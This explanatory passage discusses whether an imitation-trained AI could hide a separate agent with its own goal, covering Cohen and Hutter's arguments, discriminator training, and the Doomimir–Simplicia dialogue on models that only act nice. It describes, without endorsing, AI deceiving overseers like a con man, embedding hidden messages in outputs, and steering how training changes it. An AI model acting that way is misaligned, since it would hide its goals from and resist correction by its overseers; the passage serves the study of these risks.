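The answer about the hidden agent depends most on the training method. A model that secretly had another goal would need one part that predicts what a person would do and another, the agent, that decides whether to output that prediction. During training, the agent's only useful decision is to output it every time, which Cohen and Hutter point out takes no intelligence. Each training step adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the person's actual action, so training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. The agent can't prevent this, because any other decision would lower the model's score. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the argument conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

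An agent trained with a discriminator would have more freedom, because it could choose among all the answers the discriminator rates equally human, including ones with hidden messages, without losing reward. These choices might let it influence how training changes it, though nobody has shown that it could.

Cohen and Hutter also observe that Hubinger and colleagues, who first published this argument in 2019, took their examples from reinforcement learning, not imitation. This is less reassuring for adversarial imitation, because SeqGAN, GAIL and GAD all train their generators by reinforcement learning.

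*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents the wider disagreement as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk without being drunk, and argues that predicting what nice people say is likewise different from being nice. Simplicia answers that people only need the AI to behave nicely, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. She adds that a superficial imitation must behave differently from the real thing under some conditions.

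Her example is a game-playing program that learned to run to the right end of each level, because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. He also points out that a con man may repay a $5 loan so that he can borrow more later. A discriminator can correct the first kind of error once training includes a level with a misplaced coin, but it would need examples of what the con man does with a large loan to correct the second.

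Doomimir's argument also relies on training with human ratings, which rewards an AI for whatever makes people approve. Pure likelihood training doesn't create this incentive, but adding a discriminator creates a similar one, because the generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its output for a person's.

Current language models are trained to do more than imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the leading ones as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for moving away from a purely predictive model. They argue that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the predictive model is a Bayesian one, which weighs many possible explanations of the behaviour it has seen.
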